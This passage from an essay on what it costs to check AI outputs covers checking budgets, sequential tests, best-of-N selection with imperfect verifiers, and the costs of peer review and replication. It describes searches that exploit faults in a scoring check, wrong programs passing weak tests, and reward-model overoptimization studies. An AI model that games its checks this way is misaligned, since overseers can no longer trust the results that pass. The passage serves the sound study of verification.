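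Often nobody knows p. If the company believes that 2% of such plans are wrong when the true figure is 20%, it spends $3,300 too little on checking, and its total cost rises by about $9,700. A company that has no idea can set p to 1, which assumes the plan is wrong and gives a budget of about $9,400. If the true figure is 20%, its total cost is only about $1,200 higher than it would be with the best budget.

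Lijo tested how a mistaken p affects an AI reviewer, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5. The reviewer checked short briefs, each with nine figures from company filings, and some briefs contained one planted error. Its instructions counted each lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error as ten hours lost. In 40 briefs with a true error rate of 30%, the reviewer missed no errors when it had the correct rate. When the instructions gave the rate as 3%, it looked up about seven fewer figures per brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of the briefs. This saved 21 minutes of checking per brief but lost an average of 135 minutes later. Telling the reviewer to treat the 3% as unverified made little difference.

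The reviewer's amount of checking also changed more abruptly than the formula suggests. Across low to high error rates, it looked up either none of the figures or all nine in 96% of its reviews. It switched close to the point where a full check became worthwhile. The test covered one model on one kind of task, and human experts may behave differently.

A good track record could justify skipping the check, but only if it is long. Lijo calculates that to be 95% confident that the error rate is below some threshold, a company needs a number of audited answers equal to about three divided by that threshold, all of them correct. For the network plan, checking is worth its cost only if the error rate is above 0.14%, so the company would need nearly 2,100 correct plans in a row before it could stop. Generating them would cost more than $10 million, so few buyers of answers this expensive will ever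 have enough evidence to stop checking.

The person who sets the budget may also bear only part of the loss. Suppose a contractor checks the network plan at its own expense and its contract caps its liability at $50,000. Its best budget is $2,800, which leaves an expected loss of almost $29,000, and the freight company bears nearly all of it. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, analyze this conflict between a worker and an employer with a similar model of checking. In their model, a tiny difference in two workers' ability to spot errors may lead one to check AI output and the other to pass it on unchecked, even though both are well informed and doing what is best for themselves. An employer who wants more checking can change what the worker stands to lose, or set the checking budget directly.

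The formula fails in a different way when the possible loss is very large. If a wrong answer could cost $1 trillion, the formula gives a checking budget of only about $27,000. It assumes that experts can keep halving the miss rate until they overlook one fault in roughly 140 million, which no panel could do. If the miss rate stopped falling at 1%, the remaining expected loss would be $2 billion. If nobody can put a limit on the loss, the formula gives no budget at all. In such cases the buyer should try to reduce the stakes, for example by acting on the answer in small, reversible steps, and be prepared not to use it.

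Finally, the formula assumes that the company can buy as much expert time as it wants. Suppose it has two plans to check, with stakes of $1 million and $10 million, but the only qualified experts have just $10,000 worth of time available. Without that limit, the best budgets for the two plans would add up to about $17,600. With it, the company should spend about $3,300 on the smaller plan and $6,700 on the larger one, which leaves an expected loss of about $39,500. Another $1,000 worth of their time would prevent about $11,600 of that loss, so the company could reasonably pay several times the experts' usual fee for it.

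Sometimes a company can't get an answer checked properly at any price. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* argues that scarce expertise and slow feedback can make a check uneconomic even when it is technically possible. Software companies may already be short of people and processes for this work. *Beyond Code Generation* (Bhati, 2026) discusses a study of more than 100,000 developers in which autonomous coding agents raised the number of code changes by 180% but software releases by only 30%. Bhati attributes the gap to later stages such as review and testing, and recommends matching the depth of review to the risk of each change. When a company can't hire more reviewers, reviewing a harmless change to the documentation leaves less time to review a change that could expose customers' data.

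### When a check can change the decision

Checking is worth paying for only if the result could change what the buyer does. Decision theorists generalized this idea in the 1960s. Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer popularized a way to calculate what a sample of evidence is worth before collecting it, and in 1966 Ronald Howard published a theory of the value of information, which is the most a decision-maker should pay to learn something before choosing.

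The planner's $1,500 check shows how the calculation works. As before, one timetable in five is faulty, and a faulty one costs $200,000. Suppose the company can instead keep its old timetable and give up $20,000 in savings. Without a check, adopting the new timetable has an expected cost of $40,000, so the company should keep the old one.

If the planner passes the new timetable, the chance that it is faulty falls to 2.6%, and the company should adopt it. If she rejects it, the company keeps the old one. The expected cost with the check is $8,400. The check is therefore worth $11,600, far more than the planner's fee. A perfect check would bring the expected cost down to $4,000, so no check could be worth more than $16,000.

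The planner's check has no value if the stakes are low enough or high enough. If a faulty timetable costs less than about $24,000, the company should adopt the new one even after she rejects it. If a faulty timetable costs more than $780,000, the company should keep the old one even after she passes the new one, because the remaining 2.6% chance of a fault is too high. Paying her would be a waste unless she could make her check more accurate. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about AI agents deciding whether to act on stored information. Once the possible harm passes a certain level, no result from the available check would justify acting, so the agent should abstain without running the check.

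### When to stop checking

A buyer does not have to fix the whole budget in advance. It can stop paying the experts if they find a serious fault in the first hour, or ask for more opinions if the first ones conflict. During the Second World War, the statistician Abraham Wald developed a precise rule for such decisions. *Sequential Method of Sampling for Deciding Between 2 Courses of Action* (Wald, 1945) describes collecting cases until the total evidence is strong enough to choose between two actions. The investigator decides beforehand how much risk of each kind of mistake to accept.

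Suppose the freight company can buy independent opinions on the network plan for $500 each. An expert objects to 80% of faulty plans and 20% of sound ones, so each objection multiplies the odds that the plan is faulty by four, and each approval divides them by four. The odds start at 1 to 4. The company adopts the plan if they fall to 1 to 1,024, which takes four more approvals than objections, and rejects it if they rise to 16 to 1, which takes three more objections than approvals. Otherwise, it buys another opinion.

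This procedure has a miss rate of about 0.4% and a false alarm rate of about 1.6%. It needs about six opinions on average, which cost $3,100. A panel of fixed size would need fourteen opinions, or $7,000, to keep both error rates that low. *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test* (Wald and Wolfowitz, 1948) proved that no other test between two simple alternatives with error rates as low needs fewer observations on average. The calculation above assumes that the experts make mistakes independently. If they tend to miss the same errors, four approvals are much weaker evidence than the calculated odds imply.

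Recent work applies the same idea to AI checkers. *Sequential Sampling for Binary Classification* (2026) extends Wald's problem to a buyer who must also choose which language model to ask next, when the models differ in price, speed and accuracy. *Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints* (2026) gives a procedure that accepts an answer if an AI checker's score is above an upper threshold, rejects it if the score is below a lower one, and otherwise asks an expert. It also sends the expert a random selection of the high- and low-scoring answers and uses the results to adjust the thresholds. For an expensive answer, this kind of procedure can reserve expert hours for the cases that cheaper checks leave in doubt.

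### What published cost comparisons count

Published estimates of what AI saves often leave out the cost of checking. In *Cost-of-Pass*, Erol, El and colleagues (2025) define the cost of a correct answer as the cost of one attempt divided by the chance that it succeeds. If the network plan costs $5,000 and is right 80% of the time, its cost-of-pass is $6,250. They compare the cost of using the cheapest AI model with the cost of hiring a human expert, whom they assume to be almost always right. They found that the cost of solving complex quantitative problems had halved every few months, and that majority voting, which runs a model repeatedly and takes its most common answer, rarely improved results enough to pay for itself.

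The formula has no term for checking, because researchers who test models on benchmark questions already have the answers. The freight company doesn't know which attempts succeeded. If it spends $7,100 checking each plan and orders a replacement whenever the experts reject one, an accepted plan costs about $15,100 on average, more than twice the cost-of-pass. *When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?* (Emadi, 2026) finds similar omissions in other research on AI spending. Some studies treat a question as solved if any of 100 answers is correct, but leave out the cost of finding the correct one. Others omit the cost of training the model that picks the winner.

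OpenAI included review in its cost estimates for GDPval, a benchmark of work tasks from 44 occupations. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, estimated that an expert took an average of 404 minutes to complete a task unaided, at a cost of $361. Reviewing a model's work took 109 minutes and cost $86. In their simplest scenario, an expert tries the model once, reviews the output and does the whole task again if it is unsatisfactory. The expected cost is

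M + R + (1 − w)H

where M is the model's cost, R is the cost of review, H is the cost of the expert's own work and w is the share of tasks on which graders preferred the model's output to a human expert's. For GPT-5, w was 39%. The model itself cost about 76 cents a task, so the total came to roughly $307. Patwardhan and colleagues also considered an expert who keeps asking the model for new versions until one is satisfactory. With unlimited tries, the expected cost is (M + R) ÷ w.

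| Model | Output preferred to an expert's | Speed gain, model's time only | Speed gain, one try with review | Speed gain, repeated tries with review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327× | 0.87× | 0.46× |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186× | 1.02× | 1.06× |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161× | 1.08× | 1.28× |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90× | 1.12× | 1.39× |

GPT-5 was 90 times as fast as experts before counting review and rework, but only 12% to 39% faster after counting them. Using experts alone initially appeared to cost 474 times as much as using GPT-5. With review and rework included, it cost 1.18 times as much if GPT-5 had one try, or 1.63 times as much if it had repeated tries. With GPT-4o, experts would have finished sooner by doing the work themselves.

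Review cost more than a hundred times as much as generation, so doubling the price of GPT-5 would have barely changed the total cost. A rule that allowed spending 20% of the compute bill on checking would have paid for about 12 seconds of the expert's time.

These estimates may understate the savings. Patwardhan and colleagues assume that an expert who rejects a draft starts again from nothing, although many drafts need only a small repair. They acknowledge that reviewers would also get faster with practice. Lijo recalculated the one-try figure with repair times ranging from zero to a full redo, and got a speed gain between 1.12-fold and 3.56-fold. Even a model that never made a mistake would reach only the upper figure, because an expert would still spend 109 minutes reviewing each output. Newer models may get closer to that limit, but they can't pass it unless experts review faster or skip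 some of the review.

The estimates are also too optimistic because they assume that reviewers catch every unsatisfactory output. Patwardhan and colleagues warn that the estimates leave out the cost of catastrophic mistakes. Experts who examined a sample of GPT-5's failures rated about 3% of them catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong. Suppose that reviewers miss one in ten of these and that experts working alone never make them. With one try, the model saves $54 a task, but missed catastrophic mistakes would wipe out that saving if they cost more than about $30,000 each on average.

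## Why trying more candidates demands a stricter check

When a buyer pays for many attempts and uses a check to choose one, as the freight company did with its thirty timetables, a wrong answer can reach the buyer only if the check passes it by mistake. The more attempts the buyer checks, the more chances there are for such mistakes. When right answers are rare, the wrong answers that pass can easily outnumber them.

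### One right candidate in a thousand

Suppose the company wants a network plan so demanding that only one candidate in 1,000 is right. An automatic check passes 1% of wrong plans and rejects 10% of right ones. Out of 100,000 candidates, 100 are right and 99,900 are wrong. The check passes 90 of the right ones and 999 of the wrong ones, so only about 8% of the plans that pass are right.

If r is the share of candidates that are right, a the false alarm rate and m the miss rate, the share of passing candidates that are right is

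r(1 − a) / [r(1 − a) + (1 − r)m]

Removing the false alarms would barely help, since 100 right plans among 1,099 is still only 9%. For 90% of the passing plans to be right, the check can pass only about ten of the 99,900 wrong ones, which requires a miss rate near 0.01%. The rarer the right answers, the more attempts it takes to find one, and the miss rate has to fall in about the same proportion:

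| Share of candidates that are right | Average attempts to find a right answer that passes | Miss rate needed for 90% of passing answers to be right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 11 | 1.1% |
| 1 in 100 | 111 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,111 | 0.01% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1.1 million | 0.00001% |

A loose check also makes the search look cheap. If the company stops at the first plan that passes, it makes 92 attempts on average with the 1% check and 1,000 with the 0.01% check. At $10 an attempt, the loose check saves about $9,000 of computation, but the plan that passes is usually wrong.

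Human experts can still examine the plans that pass, but they would need to review about twelve, on average, to find a correct one. Under the budget rule for the $1 million plan, a 92% chance of error justifies spending about $9,300 on expert time per plan instead of $7,100. Twelve reviews would therefore cost more than $110,000. With the stricter automatic check, the experts would need to review only slightly more than one plan, on average, to find a correct one.

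Allowing more attempts does not make a passing answer more reliable. Emadi works through a case in which 20% of candidates are right and the check passes 90% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones. If the system returns the first answer that passes, that answer is right 82% of the time, however many attempts are allowed. A higher limit only makes the system more likely to return something, right or wrong. If a right answer is worth $1 and a wrong one costs $5, each further attempt loses two cents on average, even when computation is free.

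Spending money on a better check can therefore help more than spending it on candidates. In another of Emadi's invented examples, a cheap selector leaves enough money for ten candidates and picks a right answer 65% of the time when there is one to pick. The system returns a right answer 58% of the time. A more expensive selector leaves enough for only six candidates but picks a right answer 95% of the time when there is one, which raises the system's overall rate to 70%.

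### What a second check adds

Two checks that each miss 1% of wrong plans will together miss 0.01%, provided their errors are independent. If the 1,089 passing plans go through a second, independent check with the same error rates, it passes 81 of the 90 right ones and about 10 of the 999 wrong ones. The share of passing plans that are right rises from 8% to 89%, but the two checks together reject 19% of the right plans.

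The result is very different if the plans that fooled the first check are also likely to fool the second:

| Share of the first check's misses that the second repeats | Wrong plans that pass both | Share of passing plans that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 10 | 89% |
| 10% | 100 | 45% |
| 50% | 500 | 14% |
| 100% | 999 | 7.5% |

In the last row, the second check does slight harm, because it removes right plans and no wrong ones.

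AI judges share many of their errors. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, analyzed published answers by the language model Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, with verdicts from eight AI judges. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the average judge accepted about half of the 11,015 wrong answers. A third of those answers fooled six or more judges, compared with the roughly 15% expected if the judges had erred independently.

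Iyengar then replaced one verdict from a randomly chosen judge with the majority of nine verdicts. On MATH-500, the majority accepted 53.4% of wrong answers, up from 50.7%, and 95.5% of right answers, up from 93.1%. Acceptance rose proportionally more for wrong answers, so the extra verdicts did not help. On the science questions of GPQA, the majority accepted a quarter fewer wrong answers and slightly more right ones. With 64 candidates per question, the share of questions that ended with a right answer rose by 4.8 percentage points. A buyer can test whether a second check would help by collecting wrong answers that passed the first check and counting how many the second one catches.

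### A pass after many failures

The calculations so far assume that the buyer knows how rare right answers are. The buyer usually does not know this, but the number of failed attempts is evidence about it.

Suppose half of the company's planning problems are easy, where one candidate in ten is right, and half are hard, where one in 10,000 is right. The check again passes 1% of wrong plans and rejects 10% of right ones. A plan that passes on the first attempt is right about 83% of the time. A plan that passes after fifty rejections is right only about 8% of the time, because an easy problem would almost certainly have produced a passing plan sooner, so the problem is probably hard.

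Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this pattern in short programming tasks. Each model wrote 200 programs per task. The researchers checked the programs with the original tests from a benchmark called HumanEval, and treated the results of a much larger set of tests as the truth. One program that passed the original tests was supposed to pick the positive numbers out of a list, but it also cut decimals down to whole numbers. The original tests missed the fault because they contained only whole numbers.

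They then scored each search. A right program earned 1 point, a wrong program that passed lost up to 8 points, and finding nothing scored zero. With a 4-point penalty, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they compared, even though they treated computation as free. The models solved the easy tasks within a few attempts, and the later passes came mostly from hard tasks, where wrong programs were more common. With a large enough penalty, the best number of attempts was zero. The limit varied between models. For the Code Llama models, wrong passes increased slowly, so many more attempts were worthwhile when the penalty was small.

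Newer models solve nearly all such tasks, but the arithmetic applies to any task where right answers are rare and the check is imperfect.

Iyengar also measured how strict a check should be on an AI agent's repairs to real software. A second model estimated the chance that each repair worked. With a single attempt, discarding repairs rated below 50% reduced the share of problems solved from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the filter threw out good repairs with no others to replace them. A planning method fitted to earlier results chose no filter for one attempt, a lenient one for two, and a stricter one for four or more.

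When an answer is picked from many candidates, the amount of computation is some evidence about the chance of error. But the useful figure is the number of rejected candidates, which may not be clear from the total bill. A $5,000 plan picked from 500 short attempts needs a stricter check than a $5,000 plan from one long attempt. The buyer should ask how many attempts there were and how many passed.

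### When the check gives a score

Many checks give a score instead of a verdict, and the buyer takes the candidate with the highest score. That candidate is probably good, but its score is probably too high. Smith and Winkler named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). In their simplest example, three options are all worth zero, and each estimate is unbiased but has a random error with a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85. The overstatement shrinks when the true values are further apart, and this pattern still held after Smith and Winkler corrected some of the paper's figures in 2007.

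It grows with the number of candidates. Suppose the true savings from the company's timetables vary with a standard deviation of $10,000, and a quick simulation estimates them with an independent error of the same size. If both follow the normal distribution, the results are:

| Candidates | Estimated savings of the winner, above average | Its true savings, above average |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $21,800 | $10,900 |
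| 100 | $35,500 | $17,700 |
| 1,000 | $45,800 | $22,900 |
| 10,000 | $54,500 | $27,200 |

The company should halve the winner's estimated advantage before comparing it with the price of the search. In general, the share of the advantage that is real equals the variance of true quality divided by the variance of the scores. A new estimate of the winner, with independent errors, would not have this upward bias.

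In this example, more search still helps, but less than it seems to. With real scoring systems, more search can make the result worse. Suppose one candidate in 1,000 exploits a fault in the simulation and scores higher than any timetable that doesn't. Ten candidates have a 1% chance of including one of these, and 1,000 have a 63% chance. With 10,000, the winner is almost certainly one of them. The same problem occurs in programs that rank molecules as possible drugs.

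Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the decline in a controlled setting. A reward model is a model trained to predict which of two answers people would prefer. Human judgments are expensive, so they let one large reward model, with 6 billion parameters, stand in for the truth. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its choices, then used those to pick the best of up to 60,000 answers. As the number of candidates rose, the true score of the winner first increased and later fell, while the smaller model's score for it continued to climb. The true score followed the curve

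true score = d(α − βd), where d = √(ln n − (n − 1)/n)

In this formula, n is the number of candidates, α reflects the initial gain and β reflects the damage from over-selection. The curve peaks at d = α/(2β). The formula was chosen using data on up to 1,000 candidates, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. The decline is gradual because going from 1,000 to 60,000 candidates raises d only from 2.4 to 3.2. Larger reward models and more training data gave better true scores.

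Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how much the check must improve as the search grows. They trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and used them to choose among up to 8,192 answers. The best true gain grew only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Their theory implies that the number of candidates should grow roughly in proportion to the data behind the check, so a company that searches ten times as widely with the same reward model soon stops gaining.

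*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) proves a limit on how far the top-scoring answer can fall short of a good one. One part of the limit shrinks as the number of candidates N grows, because a good answer is more likely to be among them. The other part grows with √(N·ε²), where ε² is the average squared error of the scores. If N increases 100-fold, the typical scoring error has to fall tenfold to keep this second part constant. This is a worst-case limit, and the shortfall is often smaller in practice.

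Their experiments show how much depends on the quality of the check. Phi-3-Mini, a small language model, produced 8,192 answers to each of a set of school mathematics problems, and four reward models were each tested at choosing among them. The weakest lowered accuracy by 5.6% compared with taking a single answer without selection. The other three raised it by 4.1%, 12.1% and 13.1%.

Huang and colleagues also tested a more cautious method, which sets a cutoff based on all the scores and then picks at random among the answers above the cutoff, favoring higher scores. A rare answer with an extreme score therefore cannot win every time. With the weakest reward model, this method turned the 5.6% loss into a 0.9% gain. With the two strongest, it did about as well as taking the top score. The researchers also proved that its guarantee does not weaken as N grows, so a buyer who cannot improve the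 check can use this method to make a large search less risky.

### Testing a checker as the model improves

A miss rate measured on one model's answers may not hold for another's. Iyengar found that HumanEval's original tests passed only 1.5% of wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, but 31% of those by the much stronger GPT-4o. The stronger model's passing programs can still be more reliable, as Stroebl and colleagues found, because it makes fewer mistakes. If Vicuna-7B were right 10% of the time and GPT-4o 90%, about 12% of Vicuna-7B's passing programs would be wrong, compared with 3% of GPT-4o's. But a buyer who switched to GPT-4o and still assumed a 1.5% miss rate would expect fewer than 0.2% of its passing programs to be wrong.

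Measuring the new miss rate also gets harder. *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (Cieślak and Łubiński, 2026) studies answers that must meet two conditions, with a separate checker for one of them. Suppose a timetable must avoid double-booked trucks and respect drivers' rest hours, and the company wants to test its double-booking checker. Once the AI system has learned to avoid double bookings, nearly all of its faulty timetables break the rest rules instead, so the company has almost no double bookings to test the checker on.

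If q is the share of failures that already meet the checker's condition, the number of failures an auditor must label grows as 1/(1 − q). In one experiment, training taught a model to put its answers to school mathematics problems in the required format, and q rose from 0.16 to 0.96. To see 100 formatting failures, an auditor would have needed to label about 120 failed answers before training and 2,500 afterward.

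A common shortcut for evaluating a checker is to measure how often it scores a successful answer above a failed one, whatever the reason for the failure. For the format checker, this figure fell from 92% to 51%, close to chance, even though the checker could still recognize badly formatted answers almost perfectly. An engineer who relied on the shortcut might retrain a checker that had nothing wrong with it.

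Cieślak and Łubiński tested the effect of retraining a checker on an improved model's outputs, using AI-designed programs for processing heart recordings on small devices. The checker had to reject designs that exceeded limits on time and memory. Retraining it on outputs labeled only by overall success made it worse at this in every comparison, and it let through more designs that broke the limits. Correct labels alone did not always prevent the damage, because the new outputs contained too few violations to learn from. Mixing in outputs from before the model improved did prevent it. The study used small checkers on one benchmark, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere, but keeping old failures for retraining costs almost nothing.

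### Where more search does no such harm

If a check never passes a wrong answer, searching longer cannot make the result less reliable, because every answer that passes is right. Stroebl and colleagues give proof checkers as the main example. False alarms matter less here, because the system can keep generating candidates until a right one passes.

A nearly exact check is good enough if the buyer can make it stricter with little extra computation. In Freivalds' test for matrix products, ten more rounds offset a thousandfold increase in candidates. The buyer must toss the test's random coins after the candidate is fixed, because a producer who knew the results in advance could build a wrong matrix that passes.

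Even an exact check covers only what it tests. A program can establish with certainty that no truck is in two places at once without checking drivers' rest hours. The more timetables it filters, the more likely it is to pass one that avoids every clash by keeping drivers on the road all night.

### Signs that a search is exploiting its check

The clearest sign that a search is exploiting flaws in its score is that the score keeps rising while an independent measure stops improving or falls, as in the experiments by Gao and colleagues. To see this, the buyer has to keep one test out of the search and use it to check the winners of searches of different sizes. Once the system also uses that test to select candidates, the buyer needs a new one.

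The pass rate is easier to watch. If experts expect one plan in 1,000 to be right and the check passes one in 90, either the experts were too pessimistic or at least nine-tenths of the passing plans are wrong. The company can also run the search on a problem it knows has no solution, such as serving all its customers with three trucks, so that the check has missed an error in any plan that passes.

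Near-certain scores on unfamiliar answers are also suspect. In another of Cieślak and Łubiński's experiments, a generator could produce engine designs unlike those its critic was trained on. The critic rated them 99.99% likely to be feasible, but only 1.8% were.

Answers that pass the check may also be poor in ways it doesn't measure. Stroebl and colleagues asked models to follow rules about naming, comments and length, and found that programs with hidden faults broke these rules more often than correct programs. A broken rule doesn't prove that a particular answer is wrong, but it is quick to spot and a good reason to look more closely.

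## What peer review and replication cost, and what they catch

A buyer can check an answer more closely by reading it or by doing the work again. Scientists have long done both. Studies usually go through peer review, in which other researchers in the field read a study and advise the journal's editor before it is published. Much less often, they go through replication, in which another laboratory repeats the study with new data to see whether the result holds. Researchers have measured what each method costs and what it catches.

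### The price of reading

Few journals pay their reviewers, so most of the cost of peer review is never billed. Aczel, Szaszi and Holcombe (2021), in *A billion-dollar donation*, estimated it from the 4.7 million articles that journals published in 2020. They assumed that an accepted article takes three reviews and a rejected one takes two, and that journals reject 45% of the manuscripts they send to reviewers, which makes 21.8 million reviews. In surveys, reviewers had put the time for one review at 5 to 8.5 hours. At six hours each, the reviews took about 131 million hours. They valued an American reviewer's time at $69.25 an hour, based on academic salaries, which put the American share of the work at $1.5 billion.

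At that wage, one review costs about $415. Journals also review manuscripts they reject, so each published article accounts for 4.6 reviews, which take about 28 hours and cost about $1,900. Aczel and colleagues chose cautious assumptions and expect the true total to be higher. However, the hours come from reviewers' recollections, and reviews can be much quicker. In a trial at the *British Medical Journal* (BMJ), reviewers took just under two hours on average, according to *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*. At the same wage, a review that short costs about $130.

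Some peer review is duplicated work. Aczel and colleagues estimate that the average manuscript goes to two journals before one accepts it, and the second journal usually starts over with new reviewers. If journals passed their reports on, and this saved one review per article, researchers would save about 28 million hours a year. Companies that buy similar AI answers could save time the same way, because a report on what one expert has checked lets the next expert start with something else.

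### What reviewers find when someone plants the errors

We can't measure what share of an ordinary manuscript's errors reviewers catch, because nobody knows how many it contains. Researchers at the BMJ therefore took a paper the journal had already accepted, introduced eight weaknesses and sent it to 420 reviewers (Godlee 1998, *Effect on the quality of peer-review of blinding reviewers*). The 221 who replied commented on an average of two of the eight. None found more than five, and 16% found none. Neither hiding the authors' names nor asking reviewers to sign their reports made a difference to the number found.

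*What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) reports a larger trial, which tested whether training helps. Over several months, 607 BMJ reviewers each received three test papers, each containing nine major and five minor errors. On the first paper, reviewers found an average of 2.58 major errors, missing 71% of them. Some reviewers then took a workshop or a self-taught course, while a control group received no training. On the second paper, the two trained groups found an average of 3.14 and 2.96 major errors, compared with 2.13 in the control group. Six months later, the trained groups no longer had an advantage.

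Other trials also found little benefit from training reviewers. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* combined four of them, with 616 reviewers, and found that training did not improve the quality of their reports. Cochrane, an organization that reviews medical evidence, concluded from ten studies that training may slightly improve the detection of errors. Even just after training, the better group in the BMJ trial missed almost two-thirds of the major errors.

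Reviewers who miss most of the errors in a paper can still reach the right verdict, because one serious objection is enough to reject it. In the BMJ trial, 76% of the untrained reviewers recommended rejecting the second paper. If a reviewer has a 29% chance of noticing each major error, independently of the others, the chance of noticing at least one of nine is about 95%. If the paper has only one error, the chance is 29%. An AI-written proof or network plan that is sound except for one fatal step is like the second case, so a high rejection rate for papers with many faults should not reassure a buyer. The 76% figure also doesn't measure false alarms. Journals reject nearly half of the papers they send out for review, so some of these reviewers might have rejected the paper even without the planted errors.

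Adding reviewers would help if they noticed different things. If each reviewer independently caught 29% of major errors, seven together would miss fewer than 10%, at a cost of about $2,900. But some errors are much easier to see than others. More than 60% of the reviewers who rejected the test papers noticed a flaw in how the study had assigned patients to treatments. Schroter and colleagues warn editors that reviewers are especially likely to miss errors that concern the context of a study. Seven people who read a paper in the same way will mostly report the same visible flaws. A buyer who can afford several experts would probably do better to give each one a different part of the answer to check, or a different kind of error to look for.

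The freight company can run the same experiment on its own planner. It takes a timetable that has already worked for a year, plants nine faults in it and counts how many she reports. Each test costs $1,500 of her time and measures her miss rate, which the company would otherwise have to guess. The planted faults should resemble the ones AI systems make, and the easiest way to ensure this is to copy them from timetables that failed. The company should also give her some unaltered timetables to learn how often she objects to sound ones.

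### Redoing the work

Reviewers see only what the authors wrote down. Between 2013 and 2020, the Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology tried to go further by repeating laboratory experiments from 53 influential papers published between 2010 and 2012. All but three of the papers had appeared in the *Nature*, *Cell* or *Science* families of journals. Errington, Denis and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology*, explain why the project completed only about a quarter of the experiments it had planned:

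| Stage | Experiments remaining |
|---|---|
| Selected for replication | 193 |
| Kept after exchanges with the original authors | 110 |
| Included in plans submitted for peer review | 97 |
| Included in plans the reviewers accepted | 87 |
| Started in the laboratory | 76 |
| Completed | 50 |

Many of the obstacles came from missing records. The team could not repeat any of the 193 experiments from its published description alone. For 68% of them, the team could not get the original data even after asking. The original authors were extremely helpful for 26% of the experiments, but for 32% they gave no help or did not reply. One group agreed to share a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that carries a gene into cells. More than a year later, the two institutions had not completed the legal agreement, so the team rebuilt the plasmid from scratch.

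Living material was hard to work with even when the records were good. Two-thirds of the experiments that started needed changes to the agreed plan. In one, the team gave mice cancer cells engineered to glow, so that it could track the spread of the disease from outside the body. The mice became ill, but the instruments detected no glow. The team had to select brighter cells and run a pilot study to set new timings before it could test the drug. Another experiment required a gene to be active in at least 80% of the cancer cells before they went into mice. The team obtained new cells and plasmids and tried changes that the original authors suggested, but it never reached 80% and eventually stopped.

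In that last experiment, the team never got as far as testing the original claim. *Experiments from unfinished Registered Reports in the Reproducibility Project* lists eleven papers whose replications were left unfinished after their plans had passed peer review. Four of these replications produced no results. Anyone budgeting for a replication has to allow for the possibility of spending the money without getting an answer.

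The final cost was about $53,000 per experiment, enough for journals to put about 28 articles through peer review. The average replication study took 197 weeks from selecting the paper to having the results accepted. Laboratory work took 90 of those weeks, and planning, reviewing and writing filled most of the rest.

A project in Brazil kept its costs much lower by choosing simpler work. eLife's *Scientists poised to study reproducibility of Brazilian biomedical research* reports that the Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative received a grant of about $275,000 to repeat 60 to 100 experiments in at least three laboratories each. The organizers chose three common methods and left out any experiment that would cost more than about $1,300 to repeat once. The laboratories carried out 143 of the 180 planned replications. If the grant paid for all of them, the average cost was about $1,900 per replication,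 or $3,100 for each of the 90 that the project later judged valid. The real cost was probably higher, since universities were already paying many of the people who did the work.

Laboratories seldom publish what an experiment cost them, so these sums can be compared with the cost of the original studies only roughly, using sample sizes. In the cancer project, the planned replications that used animals needed 30 on average, compared with 24 in the originals, because the team wanted a better chance of detecting the reported effect. Repeating an experiment therefore probably costs at least as much as running it the first time. But the original laboratory also paid for the ideas that led nowhere, which a replication doesn't have to do. If nine earlier attempts had failed, each costing as much as the successful experiment, a replication that cost a quarter more than that experiment would come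 to about an eighth of what it cost to generate the result.

### How many results held up

The completed cancer experiments contained 158 separate effects, such as a drug shrinking a tumor. Errington, Mathur and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology*, judged them by several standards, because there is no agreed definition of a successful replication. The choice matters a great deal. For the effects that the original papers had reported as positive, with numbers rather than only images, the results were:

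| Standard for success | Share of effects that met it |
|---|---|
| The replication points in the same direction as the original | 79% |
| The two results combined are statistically significant | 62% |
| The replication is significant and in the same direction | 43% |
| The original effect lies within the replication's margin of error | 18% |
| The replication effect is at least as large as the original | 3% |

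A statistically significant result is one that would rarely arise by chance if there were no real effect. The most lenient standard in the table, that the replication points in the same direction as the original, is weaker than it looks because pure noise would meet it half the time. Errington and colleagues counted an effect as replicated if it passed at least three of five yes-or-no tests. By that rule, 40% of the positive effects replicated, as did 80% of the cases where the original paper had reported no effect. The combined rate was 46%.

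The median positive effect was also 85% smaller in the replications than in the originals. Part of this drop is due to selection, because prominent journals prefer striking results and a result can be striking partly through luck. The same kind of selection inflates the score of the best of many timetables.

The Brazilian project, which sampled ordinary papers instead of famous ones, had similar results. Among the 45 experiments with valid replications, the success rate was between 20% and 44%, depending on how success was defined. The median difference between treated and untreated groups was 80% in the original experiments and 8% in the replications. Psychology results replicate more often. Errington and colleagues report that 64% of 307 psychology replications were significant in the same direction as the originals, with effects about two-thirds as large.

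These papers had already passed peer review, so reading lets through results that redoing the work would stop. The two methods also catch different faults. A careful reader can notice that a study assigned its patients badly, but can't tell whether a well-run experiment got a lucky result, because the report would look the same either way. If a freight company's plan rests on a simulation, an expert who reads the plan can find mistakes in its logic but can't tell whether the simulated traffic behaves like real traffic.

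Errington and colleagues point out that $53,000 is modest compared with the money researchers waste by building on a wrong finding. Under the budget rule, a company about to spend $1 million on one of these findings, with roughly even odds that it will hold up, should pay for a replication if it can wait almost four years, but most companies can't.

### When the replication is the one that is wrong

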